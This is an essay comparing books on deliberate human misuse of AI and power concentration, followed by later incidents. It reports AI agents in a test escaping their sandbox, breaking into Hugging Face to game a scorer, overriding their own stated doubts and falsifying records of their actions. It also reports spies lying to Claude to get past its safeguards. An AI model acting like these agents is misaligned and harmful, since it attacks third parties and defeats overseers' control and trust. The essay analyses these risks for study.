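Marc Goodman's *Future Crimes* (2015) takes the opposite route, starting with criminals and reaching AI from there. A writer surveying AI may be interested in criminals while the software is weak, but can forget them once it is strong enough to be frightening by itself. A writer on crime has to keep considering what a thief could do with each new machine, and a more capable machine is more useful to a thief. But a writer used to thinking about tools may assume that the machine will always do as it's told. A reader in 2015 who wanted to know what a criminal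 might do with a superintelligence would have had reason to read both *Future Crimes* and *Surviving AI*, which came out the same year.

### Owners who break no law

Chace follows one noncriminal human danger much further than the others. In his introduction he writes that automation might put the machines that produce everything into the hands of an elite, who would hold everyone else down in a "dystopian technological authoritarian regime". Or it might produce so much wealth that nobody would have to work. He hoped and believed that the second was possible. The hungry reader thought this naive because it required people to do away with greed.

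Chace called the event that would lead to one or the other the economic singularity. The name caught on to some extent, and dw2blog's *Disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024) still credited him with it nine years later. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, expected it within about three decades, well before any superintelligence. Together with what he told Roell, the article gives a fairly complete sequence:

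1. AI systems and robots become better and cheaper than people at most jobs.
2. Most people can no longer earn a living, so the state supports them.
3. The few who own the AI systems own almost everything else too, and only they take part in economic life.
4. The owners get the first and best technologies for improving bodies and minds. They become so much smarter and faster than other people that they are practically "a different species".

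None of this requires a crime, and every machine in the story does what its owner wants. The unemployment is an odd kind of accident, because the owners got the cheaper production they wanted without meaning to ruin anyone. It would be misuse if the owners later used their machines to suppress people.

Chace clearly regarded this as a lasting danger. A better brain is harder to take away than a rich family's money, which a government can tax, or its land, which a revolution can seize. He called the two groups the gods and the useless, names he borrowed from the historian Yuval Harari and described as brutal.

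However, the sequence is missing a step between being very rich and being in control. Chace writes of suppression in his introduction, but in the article and the interview he mostly expects the owners to separate themselves from everyone else. An elite that moved to an island with its robots and left other people alone would be unfair, and perhaps insulting, but it wouldn't rule them. It would need a motive to do that, most likely fear that the majority would vote to take the machines or simply take them.

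It would also need the means, which killer robots could provide. Ordinary people have traditionally restrained the powerful by going on strike, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. But people without jobs can't hurt an owner by striking, and obedient robots wouldn't refuse to fire. Votes would still count for as long as the government could make the owners pay their taxes. In his announcement, Chace mentions unemployment and killer robots together, and each looks considerably more dangerous when combined with the other.

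Chace didn't connect the elite to superintelligence either, at least when he summarised his argument. He told Nikola Danaylov (2016), in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*, that this century would bring two singularities and that people had to get both right. But the first would shape the world in which the second happened. If a small minority already owned all the AI systems, it would presumably own the first superintelligence too, and its engineers would decide what "friendly" meant. Chace's elite is still the main exception to how these surveys treat human dangers, because he expects it to outlast the early years of AI and change humanity permanently.

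### Whether the owners need customers

Martin Ford and Jerry Kaplan also wrote about owners in 2015. Kaplan asked whether robots would work for society or for a few very rich people. This is the economic route in brief, and it doesn't depend on AGI. Ford spent more time on people who lose their jobs. Chace told Roell that, in *Rise of the Robots*, Ford thought most people would go on working but many would earn too little to live on. Ford proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen.

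Chace admired the book but complained in *Two Singularities* that it "almost fizzles out at the end", because Ford seemed daunted by American hostility to anything that seemed socialist. Chace expected Americans to accept a basic income quickly once most of them were unemployable. He worried more that a basic income, though it would keep people from starving, would leave the machines with their owners and make recipients dependent on whoever could stop the payments.

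Ford and Chace shared a more hopeful belief, that the economy would shrink if ordinary people had no money to spend. In *On Economic Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Chace's prediction that falling demand would become so serious that "something will have to be done", and calls this a mistake. He argues that an economy can do perfectly well if average demand keeps growing, even while median demand (what the person in the middle spends) falls.

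An invented town shows how. It has 90 workers and ten people who own the machines.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker spends | 10 | 4 |
| Each owner spends | 100 | 200 |
| Median spending | 10 | 4 |
| Total spending | 1,900 | 2,360 |

The person in the middle spends 60 percent less, but total spending rises by 24 percent. Bakers go out of business and yacht builders use more robots.

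Hanson admitted that such an economy might be "ethically lamentable" and cause political problems. His argument is a sound objection to Chace's economics, but it implies a greater danger from an elite. If Ford and Chace were right, the owners would have a selfish reason to pay for a basic income, because they would lose money when everyone else became poor. If Hanson was right, the owners could do without those customers, and people would have to rely on the owners' kindness or on a government strong enough to tax them.

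### *The Economic Singularity* (2016)

Chace devoted a book to the subject the following year, *The Economic Singularity: Artificial intelligence and the death of capitalism*. In the synopsis on his website, he argues that most people will be unable to work for money within a few decades. He calls the belief in basic income "only partly correct" and says that people will probably need an entirely new economic system. He notes in passing that robots are becoming safe to be around, "except the military ones".

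Much of the argument concerns whether the unemployment will happen at all. Hanson complained that Chace, like Ford, relied on impressive demonstrations, which people had also cited in every earlier wave of automation. He accepted that machines would eventually do most jobs but thought it would probably take centuries. In an article about his book *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) responded to the common argument that people will invent new jobs. By his account, 80 percent of the job categories in American labour statistics already existed in 1900, and 90 percent of Americans work in them.

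Those figures suggest that new kinds of job are rarer than people imagine, but they are less alarming than Chace supposed. Machines have taken over much farm and factory work since 1900, and if nine in ten people are still in old occupations, most of the displaced workers must have found work in old occupations too. To justify his alarm, Chace would need to show that AI will enter all those occupations at once, as he believed machines that recognise images and understand speech would.

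The article doesn't mention the owners. It warns of "massive social unrest" during the move to a new economy, so the threat to order seems to come from the unemployed rather than an elite. The book apparently goes further. David Wood, who chaired the discussion group London Futurists, wrote in an endorsement that Chace's singularity threatened "the end of capitalism itself, and potentially the fracturing of the human species". A podcast summary by Aibrary, a weaker source than Chace's own writing, also credits him with a possible remedy in which people own the machines collectively and manage them through a blockchain, a shared record that no central authority controls.

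Collective ownership at least targets the right problem, because it would stop the third step in the sequence and not just soften the second. Using a blockchain also makes sense, since a government that owned every machine on the people's behalf would be another small group with no one to check it. But a shared record of who owns each robot can't make the present owners give them up, and an elite with obedient machines would be well placed to refuse. The transfer would have to happen while owners still needed workers, soldiers and votes, and in 2016 most economists did not think there was anything to prepare for.

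Stuart Armstrong, who endorsed the book, thought it was important for people to write such books, "not because the future will necessarily happen exactly in the way described", but so that people would be ready if it did.

The later essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) questions whether owning an AI economy would, by default, let people live comfortably off it when AI systems compete. The essay is about humanity as a whole, but if its doubts are justified, they also apply to Chace's elite. Owners who let AI systems manage their companies might earn more than owners who insisted on deciding everything themselves, and eventually drive them out of business. By then, the remaining owners might no longer know what their companies were doing. They would still legally own the machines, but to become the gods of Chace's story, they would also need the machines to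 keep obeying them.

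## The better-known books on the same questions (2014–2020)

Chace's elite would keep its power only as long as its machines obeyed it. The better-known books on AI risk give far more space to whether anyone could keep a superintelligence obedient, but they also cover tyrants, spies and killer robots.

### Bostrom's leading project

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI project six months ahead of its nearest rival. Each project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for the first nine months, then speeds up for the last three, when the AI is the main force behind its own improvement. The leader therefore has a superintelligence three months before its rival's progress speeds up. Bostrom thought such a leader could disable its competitors and set up a singleton, which might be a democracy or a tyranny.

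Bostrom distinguished the people who build the machine from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its scientists answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. A lone hacker might conceivably build the first superintelligence, but Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any promising project at home and thought they might try to acquire foreign ones by theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest. A head of government is therefore a more likely threat than a criminal.

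Bostrom gives several reasons why people in this position might not take over the world. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Some refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, and revolutions have often disappointed the revolutionaries. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep the existing rules.

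The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent intellectuals, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. Conquest would have killed an enormous number of people, but Bostrom pointed out that it would be much more tempting for a country that could disarm every other country by pressing a button, without hurting anyone.

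He observed that an AI acting as a single agent, unlike an organisation of people, wouldn't have to worry about fellow conspirators. One person with an obedient AI would hardly have to worry about them either. A dictator needs accomplices because he can't do all of a country's surveillance, fighting and administration himself, but the AI could. Obedient AI would therefore remove one of the main restraints on Bostrom's list and also lower the cost.

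Bostrom wasn't sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection if a leading country took over by using superb propaganda to persuade the others to disarm, provided its aim was to create a fair world government. One objection is that people who gave in to irresistible propaganda did not really agree to anything. Another is that most conquerors have claimed to be acting for everybody's benefit.

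After this, Bostrom writes mostly about what the AI might do, and little about what people might do with it. He accepts that whoever controls a superintelligence has great power, but writes that "the more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself". He then lists what the system could do, including breaking into computers, manipulating people and designing weapons. An owner who kept control could use the same skills, but the scenario that follows is about an AI that hides its abilities from its programmers and perhaps kills everyone.

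### The common good principle

Bostrom's main remedy for selfish owners is his common good principle, which holds that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and be guided by moral ideals that people broadly agree on. He also suggested a windfall clause, in which a company promises to share any profits above some very high level. In an endnote, he proposes that such a clause could cover influence over humanity's future instead of dollars, which would make it directly relevant to power concentration.

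People have a reason to accept this bargain before they know who will win. As Bostrom put it, most people would rather have a billionth of the Earth's resources than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the planet. This reasoning works well for wealth, since a second yacht adds less to life than a first, but less well for a person who wants to rule, because he can't share supremacy with everyone and still have it.

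Bostrom was also not confident that a government would honour the principle. In another endnote he warned that public oversight by one government might let that nation monopolise the gains, or let a political elite or a few officials keep them. He thought this would be worse than unaccountable altruists ensuring that everyone gained. He may be right, but outsiders would need a way to tell whether the unaccountable people were altruists.

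Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, called Bostrom's book by far the best work on its subject, but found the final chapters abstract and short of concrete proposals. He agreed that AI researchers should learn the common good principle, but doubted how much progress this was, because people had long called for values in the design of technology. Bostrom had partly anticipated the complaint. He admitted that "pious words are not sufficient", but hoped that researchers who said them might gradually come to mean them.

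### Tegmark's Omega Team

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which the AI does what it is told. A secret group inside a company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. It earns money for them, first from small online jobs and then by making films. The team moves on to technology companies, news and politics, and ends up running the world. The Omegas mean well, but they are unelected and nobody can remove them. Later, Tegmark considers what a would-be dictator could do with the same machine. He separates the question of whether the AI obeys from the question of whether its owners are decent, which Bostrom tends to treat as one.

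Tegmark also describes twelve possible futures. In the one he calls the "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use the technology it invents, so the result depends on what those people want. In another, "1984", a human surveillance state prevents anyone from building a superintelligence. This raises a problem for anyone who, like Yampolskiy, wants governments to find and stop malicious builders, because a state able to search every laboratory and laptop would have most of the powers of a tyranny.

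Tegmark's remedies are safety research and agreement about what kind of future people want. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which brought AI researchers together in January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had met in the 1970s. Four years earlier, Barrat had asked for a meeting modelled on the biologists' one. *Life 3.0* includes the principles from the 2017 meeting. The last of them is close to Bostrom's common good principle, but adds that superintelligence should not serve just one state or organisation.

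### Russell on misuse

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, devotes a chapter to misuse and begins with the Stasi, the East German secret police. It kept files on most households, and Russell cites estimates that more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. Historians more often give a much lower figure of roughly 190,000 informants in 1989, which would be about 2 percent. Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on the higher figure, is that the Stasi collected more information than its staff could process, and AI able to understand speech, text and video would remove that limit.

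Surveillance can be used to change how people behave. Russell describes software that finds people's secrets and automatically blackmails them, improving its methods based on how much they pay. When Russell suggested to a security expert in 2015 that this might soon be possible, the expert laughed and said it was already happening. AI can also tailor propaganda to each reader and learn from whether they read it. A government could go further and reward or punish citizens according to a score for good behaviour.

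Russell objects to that last scheme by applying the accident argument to a government. People who are rewarded for a measure learn to improve the measure, whether or not they improve what it was supposed to represent. Citizens would visit sick friends for the points. The state would get high scores but perhaps very little of the loyalty or kindness it wanted, even if its software worked perfectly. Like Armstrong's tyrant, it has trouble specifying what it wants. But the citizens would live under constant surveillance whether or not the state was satisfied with the result.

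Russell's most original argument about deliberate harm concerns autonomous weapons. Barrat had worried about who would be to blame when a robot killed the wrong person, but Russell worried more about how many people such weapons could kill. An army needs about a million soldiers to use a million rifles, but someone buying weapons that need no human supervision can kill a million times more people by buying a million times more hardware. Such weapons could pick out an ethnic group and leave buildings standing. Using a nuclear bomb crosses an obvious line, but attacks with autonomous weapons could grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then a hundred thousand without crossing one.

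Russell pointed out that autonomous weapons needed little intelligence, probably less than a self-driving car. Israel's Harop could already circle an area for up to six hours and destroy a target that met a chosen criterion, such as a radar signal. In 2016, the US Air Force released 103 small drones from three fighter jets, and they flew as a group. Russell did not think killer robots were the main existential risk from AI, but a superintelligence at war with humanity could use them to act in the physical world. Weapons that people had bought for their own purposes could therefore make an AI accident worse.

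He suggested countering propaganda with professional standards for fact-checkers and penalties for faking recordings of real people. A treaty could deal with autonomous weapons, but countries had been discussing one in Geneva since 2014, and some of the main participants were competing to develop the weapons.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* calls the chapter "probably supposed to be an irrelevant middle chapter" and doubts several of its dangers. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, had been around for a couple of years with little effect, and the reviewer saw no reason why a forged video should be worse than a forged photograph or memo. He was also sceptical about biased algorithms, radicalisation by social media and unemployment. Of these, only deepfakes clearly involve deliberate harm, and he did not dispute what Russell said about surveillance or weapons. He thought the chapter's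 real function was to make the later warnings about superintelligence sound normal by reminding readers of troubles they already blamed on AI.

### Dr Evil

Russell returns to malicious people near the end of *Human Compatible*. His design for safe AI is a machine that is unsure what people want and keeps learning it from their behaviour. He would have it give no weight to sadistic wishes, so a cruel user couldn't simply ask it to hurt someone. He also wants rules requiring software makers to prove that a program is safe before selling it or connecting it to the internet.

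None of this would stop "Dr. Evil, plotting world domination in his secret underground bunker", who can write his own program and leave the safeguards out. Russell worried less that such a person would succeed than that he would fail, by giving a badly designed machine evil goals and access to weapons and then accidentally losing control of it.

Russell admitted that this was a very serious policing problem. The police were already losing to ordinary cybercrime, which by one estimate had more than two billion victims and cost about $600 billion a year. As a first step he wanted an international campaign against it, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty. He hoped the campaign would also teach people that building an uncontrolled AI was suicidal. That lesson might deter a gang that wants money, but not Torres's rare agents who are willing to die.

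Russell was less keen on a proposal, which he attributed to Bostrom and others, to have good superintelligences hunt down bad ones. Yampolskiy had doubted it because the good AI might arrive too late or be too weak. Russell objected that even if it worked, people would be left "huddling in bunkers" while the machines fought.

### Ord's lasting dystopia

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord covers asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, the highest of any risk he considered. His table of estimates has no separate line for deliberate tyranny.

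Like Torres, Ord counts a dystopia from which people can never escape as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. He distinguishes three kinds of dystopia by who wants them. In the first, nobody wants the situation, as when competition forces everyone into a way of life they hate. In the second, everyone wants it because they share a mistaken ideology. In the third, a small group wants it and forces it on the rest.

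Only the last clearly involves deliberate harm, and AI matters to it mainly as a means of enforcement. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a neighbour invaded. A world government with constant surveillance and automated weapons might have no neighbours to invade it and no human soldiers to change sides. Ord's general remedy is for humanity to make itself safe, then think for a long time before doing anything irreversible. This would help against a mistaken ideology, but a small group that wants to rule has no reason to wait.

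### Who cited whom

Bostrom knew several of the lesser-read writers. In his acknowledgments, he thanks Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Shanahan for discussions, in the same long list as Tegmark, Russell and Ord. His bibliography includes five items that Armstrong wrote or co-wrote, on subjects such as AI forecasts and the spread of intelligent life between galaxies. It doesn't include *Smarter Than Us* or anything by Barrat or Yampolskiy.

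The dates partly explain this. *Smarter Than Us* came out in the same year as *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom was still checking web pages for the bibliography in late October 2013, the month Barrat's book was published. But they don't explain Yampolskiy's absence, since he had published his article on confining dangerous programs in 2012. Armstrong's clearest contribution on human rivalry is in an endnote, where Bostrom thanks him and Carl Shulman for help with the race model. In the same endnote, Bostrom repeats a report that cadets and staff at West Point thought the US government would not restrain AI research even if it risked catastrophe, for fear that a rival would get ahead.

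In his chapter on misuse, Russell mentions Ford's *Rise of the Robots* and Chace's *The Economic Singularity*, but only in connection with jobs. He says their titles summarise the concern pretty well. Brundage cites *Our Final Invention* as an example of the "journalistic books" that Bostrom had improved on. These authors therefore cited one another mostly for forecasts, game theory and unemployment, and hardly at all for ideas about malice.

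### Which books took malice more seriously?

The table compares the four famous books with work by five of the lesser-read writers. It leaves out Ford and Kaplan, who wrote mainly about jobs and wealth, and Shanahan, whose two relevant chapters cover a much wider range of topics.

| Writer | Who does the harm | Does the AI obey? | Harm | Remedy | Space given to deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
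| Barrat | States, spies, criminals | Before AGI, yes; afterwards, probably not | Surveillance, killer robots, power cuts | Partnership between AI makers and governments | A chapter on cyberattacks (21 of 268 pages) and scattered passages |
| Armstrong | Usually nobody on purpose | Usually not | Loss of nearly everything people value | Solving much of moral philosophy | Passing remarks |
| Yampolskiy | Eleven kinds, from armies to cults | Sometimes | Anything from monopoly to extinction | Criminal law, review boards | Little of his book, most of two papers |
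| Torres | Cults, ecoterrorists, loners, rogue states | Narrow AI does; a superintelligence has its own goals | Extinction or permanent tyranny | Improving people, studying their motives | Two of 14 chapters, on religion, and several articles |
| Chace | Owners, armies | Yes, for the owners | Permanent rule by an elite | A new economic system | Part of the pages on the years before AGI |
| Bostrom | The leading project or its government | Probably not | Tyranny or extinction | Collaboration, the common good principle | At most about 22 of 260 pages |
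| Tegmark | A company's leaders, a state | Yes, in the Omega story | Rule by a few | Shared principles, safety research | The opening story and some of 12 scenarios |
| Russell | Governments, criminals, Dr Evil | Today's AI does; Dr Evil's doesn't | Surveillance, manipulation, mass killing | Treaties, policing of cybercrime | About 12 of 256 pages |
| Ord | A small ruling group | The ruler's tools do | Inescapable dystopia | Avoiding irreversible choices | Part of one section |

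Page counts don't show that the lesser-read writers took malice more seriously. Barrat's chapter on cyberattacks is about 8 percent of his book. Bostrom's pages on who would control the leading project make up about the same share of his, though they include a good deal on accidents and speed. Russell's pages on malice are about 5 percent of his book, or 11 percent with the rest of his misuse chapter, which is largely about jobs. Armstrong and Chace, who are less read, seem to have given criminals and dictators less attention than Russell did.

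Page counts are a crude measure, and Yampolskiy and Torres are the two exceptions. Yampolskiy ranked malevolent design as the worst danger, which none of the four famous authors did. Torres treated the person behind the weapon as half of the problem. Both developed these ideas mainly in papers and articles, so a reader who compared only the books could easily miss them.

Bostrom and Tegmark mostly understood human power better than the lesser-read authors did. Barrat gave half a sentence to mice who plan to exterminate the cats, while Bostrom worked out why a government with such a plan might hesitate and what would overcome its hesitation. Tegmark followed the Omegas from their first earnings to world government. Russell, however, wrote more about the instruments of control than about how a ruler becomes impossible to remove, and Slate Star Codex noticed that "singleton" isn't in his index.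 Chace's account has gaps, but it describes a route to permanent rule that needs neither a superintelligence nor a coup.

### Why accidents might still come first

Bostrom and Russell had good reason to spend most of their pages on accidents. A tyrant can't use a superintelligence that nobody can control, so the question of who gives it orders arises only after engineers have solved the harder problem of controlling it. An accident with a superintelligence may also kill everyone, whereas even a dreadful ruler usually leaves survivors who might one day remove him.

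Let *p* be the chance that somebody keeps control of the first superintelligence, and *m* the chance that whoever keeps control uses it to dominate everyone else. The chance of an accident is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of misuse is *p* × *m*. In this invented example, *m* is 30 percent.

| Chance of keeping control (*p*) | Accident | Misuse | Total risk falls if *p* rises by 10 points | Total risk falls if *m* drops by 10 points |
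|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 6% | 7 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 7 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 7 points | 9 points |

When control is unlikely, work on preventing accidents does much more good than work on who gives the orders. The two are equally valuable when *p* and *m* add up to 100 percent, which here means a 70 percent chance of keeping control. Above that, work on who gives the orders is more valuable. In this model, improving control always reduces the total risk, even though it makes misuse more likely, because a controlled machine has some chance of being used by decent people. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction might not accept that trade-off.

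So the argument for putting accidents first is sound for an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to the systems in Russell's misuse chapter, which are weak enough for people to control. Governments and criminals were using some of them by 2019. Armstrong's tyrant, who wants only a list of protesters, can get one even if the control problem is unsolved.

In the model, *p* and *m* are also independent, though they are probably related. As engineers get better at controlling a superintelligence, it becomes more valuable, and the people most eager to seize it have more reason to try. Laws and treaties take years to negotiate, and starting after somebody already had an obedient superintelligence would be too late, because that person could refuse to sign.

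The example of Dr Evil weakens the argument from the other side. If Russell is right that Dr Evil would lose control of his machine, then Dr Evil is another source of accidents. He is also a worse risk than an honest laboratory, because he has no interest in anyone else's safety rules and starts by giving the machine weapons. Police who arrested him in time would therefore also prevent an accident.

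## Later cases and experiments set against the books' claims

Miles Brundage, who had found the last chapters of *Superintelligence* abstract, later led a more concrete project. In February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired a workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. Specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism discussed possible attacks and then defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. A year later 26 authors published the result, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), though they still disagreed about a good deal.

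"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) divided the subject into three areas. Digital security covers break-ins and fraud, physical security covers drones and other machines that can hurt people, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. In each area, the report predicted that AI would make old attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, and make some new ones possible. For example, a swindler in 2018 had to choose between writing a careful message to one victim and sending a crude one to a million people, but software that could write careful messages would let him send one to each of the million.

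Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out mass unemployment, the main subject of Ford and Chace, and the race between developers that Armstrong had modelled. The dangers they did cover were roughly those Barrat had expected in the years before AGI.

Their reference list includes *Superintelligence* but none of the eight lesser-read books, even though Armstrong, who wrote one of them, attended the workshop, and Yampolskiy, who wrote another, was one of the 26 authors. The conclusion warns of powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property. Yampolskiy had used almost the same words in 2015, but the nearest citation is to a page of Bostrom.

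### Spies who delegated the work

Barrat expected both states and criminals to use AI for cyberattacks. One later case supports his prediction about states. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company named GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude, Anthropic's AI system, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

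The estimate matters because spying takes a lot of skilled labour. If AI does 80 percent of the work, the same staff can run five times as many operations, and at 90 percent, ten times as many. The saving was even larger in two examples from Anthropic, in which Claude worked for hours and a person spent a few minutes reviewing the results. At the midpoints of Anthropic's ranges, the person contributed about 4 percent of the total time in one example and 5 percent in the other.

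These figures warrant caution. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and does not explain how it compared a minute of human judgment with an hour of routine searching. It names no victims and publishes neither its evidence for blaming China nor technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. It could see what the group did with Claude but not with other AI systems. Anthropic also sells AI and recommends it for computer defence in the same report, so it benefits if readers believe that AI is powerful for both attack and defence. On the other hand, it had to admit that its own product had helped spies, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

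Claude also made mistakes. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check what it told them, which reduced the labour it saved. This is also a real example of an unreliable AI partly protecting the people its user wants to harm.

The case is weaker evidence on whether AI would let amateurs do the same, as Barrat had inferred from Stuxnet. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, and Claude supplied much of the skill needed to use them together. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out large attacks of this kind. But GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, and it had built the system that divided the work among copies of Claude. It also stole information rather than damaging machinery, so the case provides little evidence about Barrat's long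 power cut.

The campaign belongs in cell b of Yampolskiy's grid, where people deliberately use a released system for harm. It was misuse rather than malevolent design, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The spies got around that training by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

### An attack nobody ordered

For Yampolskiy, the worst danger was malevolent design. In July 2026 OpenAI had an accident with several features that he had associated with malice.

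OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself) a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent had to exploit the weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the people who wrote them hadn't realised. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble.

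OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed an investigation by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

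The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the task, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's account, also found no sign of malice. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

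The incident also bears on an old objection to the accident argument, that a clever enough machine would understand what people wanted. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then set the worry aside because it still needed a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent, which had no authority over it, posted the word "GO". Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, but these agents could correctly describe the limits of their task and then ignore them. Nobody could test for this gap between understanding and action in 2015. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

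| | GTG-1002, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | People | AI agents |
| Did anyone want the victim harmed? | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | In place, but the spies deceived Claude | Reduced for the test |
| Known result | A handful of break-ins | Access to many Hugging Face servers and some private data, then to OpenAI's own systems |
| Yampolskiy's cell | b (on purpose, after deployment) | Mostly c (by mistake, before deployment) |

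Cell c fits the Hugging Face attack best because OpenAI's training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating that the company did not want. But agents also picked up goals from one another, which sounds more like Yampolskiy's row for systems that become dangerous independently, though none of them rewrote its own program. The attack is also hard to place in a column, because the main model behind it was for internal research and OpenAI had never planned to release it, yet it harmed another company. Yampolskiy's division between before and after deployment is less useful if a system can get out during testing.

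### Is malice still the worst case?

The accident weakens Yampolskiy's better argument, that a malicious builder can respond to defenders and a bug can't, though one accident can't refute his claim about the worst possible system. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service on which agents had been leaving messages, which erased the message board. The agents had made a new one by 8 July. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. When the agents that cause an accident can adapt and hide what they did, defenders have many of the problems they would have against an enemy.

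Later events give some support to Yampolskiy's side of the argument. OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections it uses in released products. When it later tested its standard ChatGPT instructions and software, it found that they could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around them. OpenAI can apply such protections more widely and has good reason to, but a malicious builder like Russell's Dr Evil would leave them out.

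A person who wanted to damage a company might also get more out of the same abilities, because he could give the agents a clear target. The agents at OpenAI spent days on an attack that was no use to them, and they sometimes got in one another's way. OpenAI itself warned that as such abilities became more widely available, others might use them deliberately. The accident is therefore also evidence about malevolent design, because it showed what a group of agents can do when nobody stops them.

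### Why the published cases can't give a ratio

These cases can be counted as one of malice and one of accident, but other ways of counting make either look far more common. GTG-1002 could be one campaign, about thirty attempted break-ins or a handful of successful ones. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or the acts of 700 agents.

A larger collection of cases would have a different problem, because malice and accidents are discovered in different ways. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude, but not misuse of other companies' systems. If a group runs a model on its own computers, there may be no company able to notice misuse. A malware catalogue's entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels similar to GTG-1002. That number depends on how hard Anthropic looked and what it chose to publish, as well as on how many people misused Claude.

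Accidents inside a company can stay hidden for other reasons. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public might not have heard of them.

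Two invented worlds show how misleading the published record could be.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cases | 200 | 20 |
| Share that becomes public | 5% | 50% |
| Accidents | 50 | 200 |
| Share that becomes public | 40% | 10% |
| Published record | 10 malicious, 20 accidents | 10 malicious, 20 accidents |

Newspaper readers would see the same thirty cases in both worlds, even though malice is four times as common as accidents in World A and only a tenth as common in World B. Nobody can work out the real numbers from the published cases, because nobody knows what share of each kind becomes public.

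Outside investigators can help, but they work under limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week in July and relied heavily on AI systems that it called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data to learn, for instance, how often similar incidents happened during training. Such searches would give a better count of accidents at one company but wouldn't find people who misuse a model in private.

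### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Torres in particular worried that technology will let isolated people do harm on a scale that once required a state. An experiment is a good way to examine this claim because it avoids the problem of unpublished cases: the researchers see the failures as well as the successes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the claim by asking whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to produce a virus.

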